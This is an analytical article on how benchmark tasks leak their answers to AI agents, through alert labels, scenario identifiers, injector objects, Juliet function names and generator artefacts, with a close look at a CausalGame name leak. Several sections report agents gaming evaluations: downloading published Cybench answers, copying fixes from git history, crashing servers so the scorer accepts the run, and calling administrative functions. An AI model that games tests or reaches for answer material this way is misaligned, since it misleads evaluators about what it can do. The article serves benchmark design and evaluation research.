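# Self-labelling cues in AI agent benchmarks: how hints in test environments give away the answer, and how to remove them

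## What a discovery test measures, and how a label can defeat it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands or query databases, reads the results and chooses its next step. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well agents perform. In the usual setup, described by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the agent gets a task, an environment and some tools, acts over several rounds and produces an outcome, which scoring code compares with the correct one. Many of these benchmarks test discovery, the ability to find out what is wrong in a simulated situation, or whether anything is wrong at all. Such a test fails to measure this ability if text, a name or a field visible to the agent already states or strongly implies the answer. "Self-labelling cue" is a descriptive phrase for such a giveaway,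 which has no settled name in the literature.

Incident response, the work of keeping online services running, supplies a simple constructed example. An agent is on call for an online shop. Three alerts arrive within ten minutes, and the agent must decide which of them need action:

- Error rate above 5% on checkout-api
- Disk 91% full on orders-db
- CPU high on batch-7, false alarm, scheduled job

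The designer knows that two of the three alerts need action, because a faulty release is breaking the checkout and the database disk will fill up before morning. The alert about batch-7 needs none, because that machine is only running its usual nightly report.

An agent can find this out about batch-7 with a little work. It can pull the machine's CPU history and see whether the same climb appears at the same hour on earlier nights. A match suggests the load is routine, but a job that started on time and then hung would look the same at first. So the agent opens the job schedule, sees which job runs at that hour and for how long, and compares that with how long the load has lasted. Then it checks the services that share a database with batch-7 or wait for its output, since even a normal job can take resources that other services need. If none of these checks finds a problem, the agent can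 close the alert and give its reasons.

The agent can also get the answer from the alert itself. The label "False alarm, scheduled job" contains both the verdict and the explanation, so an agent that copies them into its report will match the answer key without making any tool calls. The label is also a clue to the other two alerts. If only the harmless alert has a label, the natural guess is that the others are real, and an agent that guesses this gets all three right. Flipping a coin for each alert would do that one time in eight.

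### What the designer wanted to measure

A test case like this one is a scenario, which consists of an environment in a given state, the material the agent sees, and a hidden correct answer. That answer is the ground truth, which the benchmark uses for scoring. The batch-7 alert is a distractor, harmless or irrelevant material that the agent must examine and set aside. The discovery challenge is the part of the task where the agent gathers and weighs evidence to work out the hidden state of the environment.

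One way to check whether a scenario still has a discovery challenge is to see whether the same alert could open a second scenario that needs a different response. An alert that reads only "CPU high on batch-7" could open either a false-alarm scenario or one in which a runaway process is overloading the machine and must be stopped. Only the history, the schedule and the state of the other services would distinguish the two, so an agent that got both right would have had to look at these or guess well. If "false alarm" is put back into the alert, the alert would be untrue in the second scenario.

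Telling such twins apart is a large part of the real job. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a 2026 survey of agents in service operations, treats an alert as a symptom and holds that incidents in distributed systems need investigation over time, because queues, retries and autoscaling can move symptoms away from their causes. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the root causes of cloud failures, some agents fixed on a prominent CPU alert and mistook the noisiest component for the source of the trouble. An unlabelled batch-7 alert would be the same kind of trap, because it appears alongside a checkout failure that matters far more.

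Security work has the same structure. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) contains 794 test cases, built at Amazon Web Services from 129 anonymised patterns of past incidents. As ground truth for each case, engineers recorded whether the alert was a true or a false positive, which facts a good investigation should turn up, and which of those facts an agent could not get from the alert itself. The false positives needed particular care because each had to look suspicious enough to set off an alert and yet be clearly benign once investigated. Examples include legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack and a storage bucket that its owner made public on purpose.

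Begimher and colleagues' own agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but correctly dismissed only 73.4% of the 319 benign cases. They put human analysts at 70 to 80% on benign cases. Clearing harmless alerts was the harder half of the task for this agent, and a "false alarm" label would give away the answer to that half. Begimher and colleagues use the term "alert parroting" for restating an alert without adding new evidence. An agent that parrots an alert labelled as a false alarm gets full marks for the verdict.

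### Construct-irrelevant easiness

Educational testers met this problem long before AI agents existed, and the concept that best fits it comes from their field. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. The attribute a tester wants to measure is called the construct. For the three alerts, the construct is something like the ability to work out from evidence which alerts need action.

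Messick named two main threats to the meaning of a score. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or it can be too broad, so that scores also vary for unrelated reasons, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge can make scores too low for poor readers who know the subject. Scores can also be too high because of construct-irrelevant easiness, where "extraneous clues in item or task formats" let some people answer correctly in ways unrelated to the ability under test. Messick called such scores "invalidly high".

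Experimental evidence for the effect existed well before Messick wrote. In *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles*, McMorris, Brown and colleagues (1972) made two forms of a social studies test and put a fault of cue, grammar or length into half the items on each. The classic length fault is a correct option noticeably longer than the wrong ones. The faulty items were easier. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the concept to people who copy an AI's answer in a test of how well they use AI.

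Zhu and colleagues set much the same requirement for benchmarks. They call it task validity, meaning that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. The batch-7 scenario fails the "only if" condition because an agent can pass without the capability. Zhu and colleagues give a cruder example from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some requests in its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, and a dummy agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. No text leaked the answer there, but an agent could still pass without the skill being tested.

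A helpful clue is a fault only if it falls outside the construct. Messick saw that this is hard to judge in simulations, because "authentic" simulations of real tasks are full of context, and people manage the complexity of that context partly by using clues in it. He called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". The name batch-7, for example, is a clue that belongs to the construct. An engineer who sees it will, and should, suspect a batch job, because real machines have names like that and knowing how to read them is part of the skill. But the name only suggests a hypothesis, since the batch machine may still be in trouble tonight. "False alarm" is a conclusion, and a monitoring rule that fires when CPU use crosses a threshold cannot reach it. If the operators had already known that the load was harmless, they would probably have silenced the alert.

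A harder case is an alert with a colleague's note attached that reads "I think this is just the nightly job". Real alerts collect such notes, and deciding how far to trust one is a skill worth testing. But a benchmark tests that skill only if some of the notes are wrong.

### How it differs from other kinds of contamination

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, draw a useful distinction between two ways a score can go wrong, based on a search of test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing the task as intended. For example, CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular software vulnerability, but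 some agents flooded the target server until it crashed, and the scorer accepted this. In at least 4.8% of the logs for CAISI's version of the benchmark, an agent succeeded through this sort of cheating.

CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, which happens during the test, from the older concern of training contamination, in which the model has seen benchmark material beforehand. Solution contamination can therefore affect a benchmark newer than the model, and it often happens through the internet. CAISI found OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 downloading published walkthroughs for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and submitting the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured solution contamination in search agents from the company Perplexity. For about 3% of questions across three well-known benchmarks, the agents found a copy of the dataset, including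 answers, on the hosting site Hugging Face. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) also counts milder cases, in which search results expose a benchmark's name or pages supply the context used to write the question.

CAISI's most important point for batch-7 is that an agent needs no internet access for any of this, because the environment itself may leak the solution. Its examples are version histories that contain the future fix, leftover solution files, and a Cybench answer string that someone accidentally left in a configuration file. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *CausalGame* (2026), agents recovered the hidden scenario from a leaked identifier.

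A self-labelling cue is a form of contamination, but an unusual one. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) offers a good test for telling contamination from grader gaming. Contamination gives the agent more information about the answer, while grader gaming leaves the agent's answer the same and changes only how the scorer treats it. By that test the batch-7 label is contamination, and it would fall under the paper's "acquired" type, which covers anything that arrives during the run. The paper also holds that acquired contamination is a property of a single run, so a benchmark's authors can never certify its absence in advance. That makes sense for an answer in a stray file, which one agent will open and another won't. It fits the batch-7 label poorly, because the label is in the opening message, which every agent reads in every run, and the benchmark's authors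 can find it before release by reading their own alerts.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), working with the UK's AI Security Institute, treat "overly revealing prompts", leaked answers and solver files as flaws in the benchmark. They group all three under "ground truth access" failures.

The same alert shows how differently the faults would look in practice, and how little one remedy does for another:

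| Fault | What it would look like with batch-7 | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training contamination | The model met this scenario and its answer in its training data | New, unpublished scenarios |
| Answer found online | The agent finds the answer key on a public website | Blocking the site or the network |
| Answer file in the environment | The agent lists a directory and opens the answer key | Deleting the file |
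| Grader gaming | The agent changes the scoring script so that any verdict passes | Protecting the scorer |
| Self-labelling cue in the task material | The alert contains "false alarm, scheduled job" | Rewriting the alert |

An unpublished test set on an isolated network with a tamper-proof scorer would still contain the batch-7 alert exactly as it stands.

### Why the agent has not cheated

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement. Read literally, this might cover an agent that copies "false alarm" into its report. CAISI's *Background* to the work explains that the definition is about measurement, so it depends on the evaluator's intent. CAISI does not limit cheating to broken rules, and does not try to judge whether the model understood, or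 should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating" more narrowly. AISI gives each task in its cyber tests a defined scope and a set of rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside the scope or that the rules explicitly ban. Reading an alert doesn't fit that definition, and it's the first thing an on-call engineer should do.

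An agent that believes the batch-7 alert has not cheated in the ordinary sense of the word; the fault lies with the test. The agent may have been careless, since a good engineer would have glanced at the schedule, but the score can't show that, because a careless agent and a careful one submit the same verdict and get the same mark. The careful one also uses more time and tool calls. If every such label in the benchmark is true, believing labels is the best policy there.

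This is also why an instruction to behave honestly does not help. Such instructions have a limited effect even on shortcuts that an agent could recognise as shortcuts. In *CheatBench* (2026), telling the agent "Don't cheat!" or asking for its own work reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a prompt about the validity of results cut their use by about 6 percentage points, from a base above 50%.

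In the batch-7 case, even a perfectly obedient agent couldn't set the label aside, because it would have read the words before it could decide not to use them. Instructing it to ignore the alert text would discard the symptom along with the label. Instructing it to investigate before deciding would produce some tool calls, which looks like progress, but the label has already given away which hypothesis to check and where, and finding that hypothesis was most of the discovery challenge. The agent will open the job schedule because the alert mentioned a scheduled job.

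Angulo and colleagues exclude prompts of this kind from their list of controls, reasoning that nobody can certify a test by relying on the good behaviour of the system being tested. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends clear rules in prompts, but mainly so that different models face the same task. It separately lists removing artifacts that leak solutions, as a change to the task itself. Reviewing transcripts, for which CAISI built a tool in 2025, can reveal that an agent closed the alert without looking at anything, but somebody still has to edit the alert.

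## How answers get into scenario text, names and traces

Whoever designs a discovery test decides on the answer before building anything. People and programs then use that answer to write the texts, start the environment and score the result. Self-labelling cues are usually leftovers that helped somebody build or score the scenario.

A constructed example shows the route. A benchmark author wants the agent to find out why payments are failing at an online shop, and begins with a short specification:

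- Scenario: cert-expiry-014
- Cause: expired security certificate on payments-gateway
- Distractor: new release of search-ui, harmless

### From specification to running environment

The author first writes the text the agent will read. The search-ui release needs a release note, so the author writes "routine release, no effect on payments". A real note would list what changed on the search page and wouldn't mention payments. The author mentions them because they are thinking about the release's role in the scenario, which is what the agent is supposed to work out. The author makes the same mistake by writing "false alarm" in the batch-7 alert.

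A language model may write the text instead, since a benchmark with hundreds of scenarios needs many tickets, logs and chat messages. If the prompt contains the whole specification, the model is likely to write a chat message such as "payments broke right when the cert ran out". *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls context-generation leakage. The study used language models to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others. Peer reviewers were concerned that leaked information might explain some of the models' success. One possible source was the aliases and descriptions added to the variables during preparation. The team then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the leakage from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that the text alone was enough to recover most of the causal graph.

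One way to keep answers out of scenario text is to withhold them from the model that writes it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a framework that tests whether agents answer from the right evidence. The model that phrases its questions receives a person, a date, an event type and a style, but never the correct answer. Code then rejects any question that contains the answer, an artifact's identifier or a phrase that gives away the verdict, and uses a fixed template after repeated failures. Withholding the answer is harder for evidence than for questions, because a chat log in the certificate scenario has to contain some trace of the expired certificate for the agent to find. The model writing the log could still work from a list of symptoms without being told the cause.

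Answers can also leak when the harness, the code that sets up and runs the test, shares a specification file with the scoring code. The harness reads the file to start the environment, and the scoring code reads it to get the right answer. Sharing the file is convenient, but anything the harness copies from it may end up where the agent can see it. In the certificate scenario, the harness might name the working directory after the scenario, so that the agent's first command prints "cert-expiry-014".

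Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, found a more direct version in AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks. One task asks for the smallest neural network that can judge positions in a board game accurately enough. Its build step writes the test positions and their correct labels into the agent's workspace. The logs don't show that the agent used them, but a program that returned the stored labels would have scored perfectly.

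*Cloud-OpsBench* builds each case from a fault plan that the agent under test never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the plan, and a second agent resets the test cluster and injects the fault. The builders then verify that the fault took effect, because Kubernetes, the software that runs the cluster, can mask a fault by repairing it. They keep the plan as a record of how they made the case.

Finally, the tool that causes the failure can leave the answer behind. A fault injector for the certificate scenario might swap the valid certificate for an expired one and leave a finished job called "expire-cert" in the job list, which any competent investigator would check. This record is easy to overlook because the scenario works just as well with it there. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults into systems of several cooperating agents. Its injector stores each fault's type, location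 and affected span (one timed step in a trace) in a separate ground-truth record. If it attached this information to the span itself, the trace that the diagnosing agent reads would contain the answer.

### The carriers, ordered by type of exposure

Shao and colleagues offer a classification that helps to order these leaks. They audited 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks, and they use "exposure" for unintended access to a shortcut that affects the score. They distinguish five sources:

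- Answer source: public material contains the answer or most of it.
- Hidden state: the agent can read withheld files, or settings that reveal what it was meant to infer.
- Generation mechanism: predictable construction makes a hidden property easy to infer.
- Interaction feedback: the evaluator's responses reveal the target.
- Evaluation pipeline: the scoring itself has a gap.

The feedback and pipeline sources deal with scoring rather than scenario content. The other three sources cover most, but not all, of the places where self-labelling cues appear.

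| Carrier | Example in the certificate scenario | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A directory called cert-expiry-014 | Hidden state, or answer source if it leads to a public solution |
| File or function name | A script called break_tls.sh | Hidden state |
| Comment | "Expired on purpose" in a configuration file | Hidden state |
| Metadata field | "role: distractor" on the search-ui release | Hidden state |
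| Injector remnant | A finished job called expire-cert | Hidden state |
| Generator artefact | Injected log lines have milliseconds in their timestamps, ordinary ones don't | Generation mechanism |
| Alert text | "New search-ui release, unrelated to payments" | None fits well |
| Selection | Only two of the shop's services have any logs | None fits well |

Identifiers can fall under two sources because some only point to the answer, while an agent can understand others, such as "cert-expiry-014", without looking anything up. In SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, one case came from a public change to the Open Library project, and the case's identifier contained the hash, or fingerprint, of that change. Shao and colleagues saw an agent copy the public repository, search its history for the fix and take the finished files. Version histories, which CAISI lists among leaks, can reveal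 more than a future fix. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which agents could read Git logs to reconstruct how a benchmark's makers had built it.

A metadata field can reveal a sample's category without giving away the task's answer. In one AutoLab task, the agent chooses training data, and each sample's source label shows whether it is an instruction-following example. Shao and colleagues count this as an exposure but don't conclude that the score is misleading, because they consider the label's effect on the final result unclear.

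The alert text fits badly because the agent is meant to read it, so it was never hidden state. Shao and colleagues' separate scale for the agent's behaviour handles this case better, because its "passive" level covers information that the agent receives without looking for it and that still influences the result.

Selection doesn't fit the generation mechanism any better, because it depends on what nobody produced. The generation mechanism covers only patterns in a generator's output, which are predictable order, shapes, seeds and templates.

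The audit also can't show how common self-labelling cues are. Of the 352 misleading traces that Shao and colleagues could classify fully, 303 involved a public answer source, 36 hidden state and only 7 the generation mechanism. But they mostly audited research and programming benchmarks, where public solutions are plentiful, and didn't cover incident diagnosis.

A program can search for cues that are carried in words. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scans everything an agent could see during a run, including files, records of model calls and the event log, for strings that suggest a leak. The scan produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and a human reader dismissed them all, because agents often write "ground truth" about test cases they invented themselves. A search like this only works if somebody has listed the right strings, and it can't find cues that come from selection or generator artefacts.

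### Juliet, where the names are the answer key

The Juliet test suite shows how a whole benchmark can come to label itself. According to the US National Security Agency's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012), it contains 61,387 small test cases for static analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it. The agency had also tested such tools on real software, but somebody had to review every reported flaw and often couldn't decide with confidence whether it was real. Artificial code avoided this problem because its makers knew where they had put the flaws.

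The file and function names show what each flaw is and where to find it. A typical file is called "CWE476_NULL_Pointer_Dereference__char_01.c", which gives the type of flaw and its number in a standard catalogue of weaknesses. The flawed code is in a function, or sometimes a file, with "bad" in its name, and a harmless counterpart has "good" in its name. The scoring rule uses these words directly, counting a report of the target flaw as correct in a "bad" function and as a false alarm in a "good" one.

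Some names also reveal why the code is safe. In "goodG2B" functions, safe data reaches a potentially dangerous operation, while in "goodB2G" functions, unsafe data reaches a safe one. A tool is supposed to discover this by tracing the data through the program. Some pairs of helper functions may contain the same code under a good and a bad name, because separate names make the tools' reports easier to score.

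A file from the later version 1.3, in the Hugging Face dataset *juliet test suite c 1 3*, contains several cues within a few lines. The function's name ends in "_bad". It sets aside room for 50 numbers in a variable called "dataBadBuffer" and then copies from a block of 100. A comment beginning with "FLAW" explains that the buffer is small, and another beginning with "POTENTIAL FLAW" is directly above the copying step. Comparing 50 with 100 would be enough to find the problem, but anyone who reads English could find it from the names and comments alone.

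The word "bad" in Juliet's function names was probably harmless in 2012, because a conventional analyser follows how data moves through a program and does not use the names. A language model processes names and comments along with the rest of the code, so Juliet became self-labelling when people began testing language models on it, even though nobody had added any cues. Juliet is also hard to place in Shao and colleagues' classification, because the names that reveal the answer are also part of the task material.

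Researchers who wanted to use Juliet with language models had to find every place where the code gave away the answer. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes the function names as "obvious indicators". Its team removed every comment and replaced or deleted giveaway words in functions, variables, printed messages and namespaces (named groups of code). In the Java version they also changed class names and removed package declarations. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a similar clean-up, which also removed the code that runs the tests.

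*ROMEO* (2021) used Juliet to check whether any labels had survived. ROMEO looks for flaws in assembly language, the low-level form of a compiled program, which has no comments. In Juliet's "suspicious comment" category, the comment itself is the flaw. Without the comments, a model could tell the flawed examples from the harmless ones only by relying on a leak, and ROMEO found no sign of one. Deleting all comments by default is risky, because in this category the comment is the only evidence of the flaw.

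### When the injector is the answer

ITBench, a benchmark for IT operations, has a similar overlap between evidence and answer key. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, tested a diagnostic agent on saved snapshots of ITBench incidents. In some scenarios, a tool called ChaosMesh had caused the failure. ChaosMesh represents each fault it injects as an object in the cluster, and the answer key lists that object as the root cause. The same object appears in the graph of evidence that the agent searches.

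On 19 scenarios, the agent had an F1 score of 0.95 for naming the root cause but scored only 0.53 for locating the fault. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly named causes. Kuvshinova and Jin attribute the gap to the visible injector, which the agent can often name without working out where the fault lies.

They also removed hints about particular kinds of fault from the agent's instructions. The root-cause score fell to 0.70, barely above the 0.68 of an earlier version of their system, but the agent still solved all five ChaosMesh cases. They acknowledge that the agent's fixed code still contained details specific to ChaosMesh, so the test did not remove every hint. They describe the remaining gain as tied to the benchmark, not as evidence of broader diagnostic skill. Deleting the object alone would not fix these scenarios, because the answer key would then name something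 the agent could not find.

### Selection

Background material takes effort to build, so scenario authors tend to build only what the case needs. If the certificate scenario has logs only for payments-gateway and search-ui, an agent can narrow the search to those two services just by listing the log directory.

Good experimental practice can have the same effect. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose failures in Kubernetes. Each trial creates a fresh namespace (a separate area of the cluster), injects one of four faults, waits 90 seconds and limits the log search to the period since the injection. This guarantees that no trial contains evidence from another, but it also removes the old errors and half-fixed problems that a real cluster accumulates. Almost anything abnormal in the logs is therefore likely to be the fault or one of its effects.

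*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) deliberately uses a decoy to single out attackers. The decoy is a storage bucket with a tempting name and invented contents, and an AI agent investigates anyone who touches it. This works as a defence because no legitimate process has a reason to open the bucket. But the test can't show whether the agent can tell an attack from routine work, because all ten scenarios simulate attacks, in an account with no production workload. Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge this and decline to report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because the test has no meaningful set of harmless cases.

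They also noticed that buckets with placeholder names and obviously fake contents attracted markedly less engagement than plausible ones. This was a small qualitative check without published counts, and it looked at visitors to a decoy, not agents taking a benchmark. Still, a benchmark distractor could plausibly fail in the same way. An agent that finds a folder called "placeholder_data" can skip it unopened and infer that the remaining folders are more likely to matter.

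### Generator artefacts and the DARPA data

A generator artefact arises when different processes produce the harmless and the harmful material, or when a single process leaves a regular pattern. Shao and colleagues show this with a causal discovery task, where a program must work out from data which variables cause which. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. An agent's program raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by considering only earlier variables as possible causes. No name or comment revealed anything, and the code looked like a reasonable modelling choice. Shao and colleagues rate this kind of exposure the hardest to detect, though they base that ranking on judgement rather than measurement.

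Fixed settings in a fault injector could have a similar effect. One fault in *When Agentic Executions Fail* delays a response by about 15 seconds. If every injected delay in a benchmark were that long and ordinary delays varied, an agent could learn to recognize the injected ones by their length.

The classic example is a set of 1999 network recordings that MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to compare intrusion detection systems. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) describes a test bed that imitated a small government site, with three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. The organisers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. They simulated the ordinary traffic because real recordings would have exposed private emails and passwords.

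Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found that many attacks differed from the background traffic in ways that had nothing to do with attacking. Every internet packet has a time-to-live value, a counter that each router lowers by one. In several unrelated attacks this value was 126 or 253, which never occurred in the attack-free training data. According to KDnuggets (2007), nearly all harmless packets had values of 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan attribute the difference to the organisers having generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines, even where both used the same network address.

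To show how much such details gave away, they built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte in the packet that opens each incoming connection, memorised the values from training and raised an alarm at any new one. The best version, which checked the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation had detected 40% to 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

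The trick worked because the attack-free recordings of the simulated network contained only 29 outside addresses that opened connections, so a new address usually belonged to an attacker. Real traffic from a university server contained 24,924 such addresses, and a public web server should regularly receive connections from new ones. When Mahoney and Chan mixed this real traffic into the recordings, the same detector found none of the attacks. The version that used the time-to-live value went from 24 detections and 4 false alarms to 5 detections and 43 false alarms.

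Other artefacts came from how tidy the simulation was. Every ordinary mail connection began with the usual greeting command, and the only two kinds of connection that omitted it were attacks. In the real traffic, about 3% of mail requests skipped the greeting. One simulated flooding attack also had faulty checksums, the numbers used to detect damaged packets. In a real attack of that type, the sending machines would have no reason to produce such errors.

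Serious detectors also picked up these patterns unintentionally. Mahoney and Chan's LERAD, which learns rules about normal traffic, detected 87 attacks in the simulated data. They judged 56% of these detections legitimate, meaning that the feature that triggered the alarm was plausibly connected to the attack. With real traffic mixed in, LERAD detected only 30 attacks, but 83% of the detections were legitimate. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) noted that the recordings were still widely used, and extracted many of the known artefacts again with their own tool.

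## What happens to scores when the answer is visible

Mahoney and Chan's detectors lost most of their detections when real traffic covered the artefacts they had relied on. Something similar happened to language-model agents in CausalGame, where a leaked identifier revealed the hidden scenario. Chen and colleagues compared runs in which agents repeated the leaked name with runs in which the researchers had masked it, and report that the visible name raised scores by 18.5 percentage points on average. The name very probably helped, but the size of the gain is less certain because of how they chose the affected runs.

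### The drone game

An agent in CausalGame designs drones that must survive flights through a hostile canyon. It sets the armour on each of seven components, such as the engine, antenna and gun, from 0 to 50. It can fly 200 test drones in up to ten batches. Then it submits one final design, and the simulator flies 1,000 drones of that design. The score is the percentage that survive, and in 13 of the 14 scenarios the agent needs 75% to win.

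A structural causal model decides which drones survive. This is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and some random noise:

X_i := f_i(Pa(X_i), U_i)

Pa(X_i) stands for the direct causes of X_i, and U_i for the noise. The agent never sees the equations. In most scenarios it starts with a record of past flights, but only for drones that came back.

In the six Antenna Trap scenarios, the best setting for antenna armour is zero, even though the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas, which makes armour look like the obvious improvement. A working antenna emits a signal that enemies can detect. An undamaged antenna adds 0.75 to the probability of detection, while a dead one cuts that probability to 30% of its base value. Storms would normally destroy the antenna early in the flight, but armour can absorb up to 80% of the storm damage and keep the antenna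 transmitting. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the university that led the work, compares this to the wartime analysts who wanted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had bullet holes. Abraham Wald pointed out that the planes hit elsewhere had not returned.

In the seven Deployment Zone Trap scenarios, the hidden cause of failure is instead electromagnetic interference, which is strongest in the low zones and missing from the agent's initial data. Drones that fly low fail more often, so they appear to need a better engine. The recommended design blocks 92.5% of the interference, with 25 points of shielding that block 1.5% each and a signal filter that blocks another 55%. One scenario in this family also changes the conditions between the test flights and the final ones. The fourteenth scenario, about noisy weather readings, is the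 only one in its family.

In one run, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B found a better design by reversing its first guess. It guessed that more antenna armour would help and raised it to 20, but only six of ten drones survived. It then suspected that the antenna was attracting enemies and set the armour to zero, and 17 of 20 survived. Its final design scored 82.5%. In a variant of the same scenario, MiMo-V2-Flash also began by adding antenna armour, and 9 of 20 drones survived. It then armoured other parts as well, never tried removing the antenna armour, and finished at 53.2%.

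### A name in an ordinary reply

The leak was in the simulator's reply to "get_action_space", a tool that agents routinely use to look up the values they may set and the equipment they may choose. The reply also contained a field for the experiment's name, with entries such as "antenna_trap", "antenna_trap_simpsons_paradox" and "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift". These are the same kind of identifier as "cert-expiry-014".

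The names differ in how much they reveal. An agent that reads "antenna_trap" knows which of seven components to suspect, and can easily try setting the antenna's armour to zero. The name "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" reveals that the environment changes, but not how. Without any flight data, DeepSeek V4 Pro concluded from this name that conditions might differ between the two stages, so a design tuned to the first could fail in the second. This insight may not have helped much. With the names masked, the models average only 32.7% on that scenario, and an agent can know that a shift is coming without knowing what to build for it.

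Chen and colleagues found the leak because some agents' reports were "suspiciously well informed". They counted a trial as leaked if the agent repeated the hidden name in its final report. Across the 13 affected models, the share of leaked trials ranged from 20% for Grok 4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1, and stronger models generally had higher rates. Survival on leaked trials was on average 18.5 points higher than with the name masked, and the difference ranged from 9 to 28 points across models.

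The patch masks the name in the simulator's reply. It also blocks access to administrative and configuration functions, which some agents had been calling. All the paper's main results come from the patched version.

In those patched results, the averages of the 30 models range from 49.5% to 68.0%. That spread is 18.5 points, the same as the leak's effect, so a leak of that size could raise the weakest model to the level of the strongest. Removing the selection bias from the flight records raised agents' survival by 8.7 points, so if both figures are right, the scenario's name helped agents about twice as much.

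### How far to trust the 18.5 points

The main weakness is that Chen and colleagues counted a trial as leaked only if the agent mentioned the name in writing. An agent that explores thoroughly and writes a detailed report is more likely to mention the name, and probably also more likely to find a good design without it, which would make the leak look more valuable than it was. An agent could also use the name without mentioning it, so the true share of affected trials could be higher than reported, even if the gain per trial was smaller.

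The mix of scenarios can also affect the size of the gain. GLM-5.1 had the largest reported gain, from 66% to 94%. The 66% matches its patched average of 66.5% over all 14 scenarios, which include two very hard ones where it scored 30.9% and 26.4%. Without those two, its average is 72.8%. So if the 66% is the overall average and the leaked trials came from the other 12 scenarios, about six of the 28 points come from the difference in scenarios rather than the name.

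The 94% is also odd because it exceeds the best achievable survival rate, which Chen and colleagues put at 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario family. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how a model could beat that. Luck can't account for the gap, because with 1,000 drones and a true survival rate of 82%, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1000), or about 1.2 points, which puts 94% about 10 standard errors too high.

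More likely, the stated optimum is not the true maximum, at least for the Antenna Trap. With the names masked, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged over 92% across three trials of one variant. The project page of Chen and colleagues shows a run on the basic antenna scenario in which 926 of 1,000 drones survived. That design had no antenna armour and 18 points of armour each on the engine and cockpit. GPT-OSS-120B's design for the same scenario also had no antenna armour, but it put 30 points on each of those two components and scored ten points lower. Armour on the other components evidently matters, but the published optimum for this family specifies only the antenna. This comparison holds whether or not the name was visible in either run, because a name can influence which design an agent picks but not how many drones survive with it.

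A score of 94% is therefore possible on a single antenna scenario, but it is hard to believe as an average over all of GLM-5.1's leaked trials. With the paper's usual three trials on each of 14 scenarios, there would be 42 trials, and 62% of them, or 26, would be leaked. Only 18 of the 42 belong to the Antenna Trap family, so at least eight leaked trials would have to come from the other two families, where the stated optimum is 80% or lower and no model's patched average on any scenario reached 79%. For the overall average to be 94%, GLM-5.1 would have had to lose almost no drones in the 18 antenna trials. Chen and colleagues don't give trial counts for the leaked runs, so the 94% may come from a smaller or different set. It is a poor guide to how much a typical leaked trial gained.

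The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. All 13 affected models did better on their leaked trials, and the name appears in DeepSeek V4 Pro's logged reasoning. A firmer estimate of the size would require rerunning each scenario with the cue masked, comparing the results with unmasked runs of the same scenario, and counting every trial regardless of what the agent wrote.

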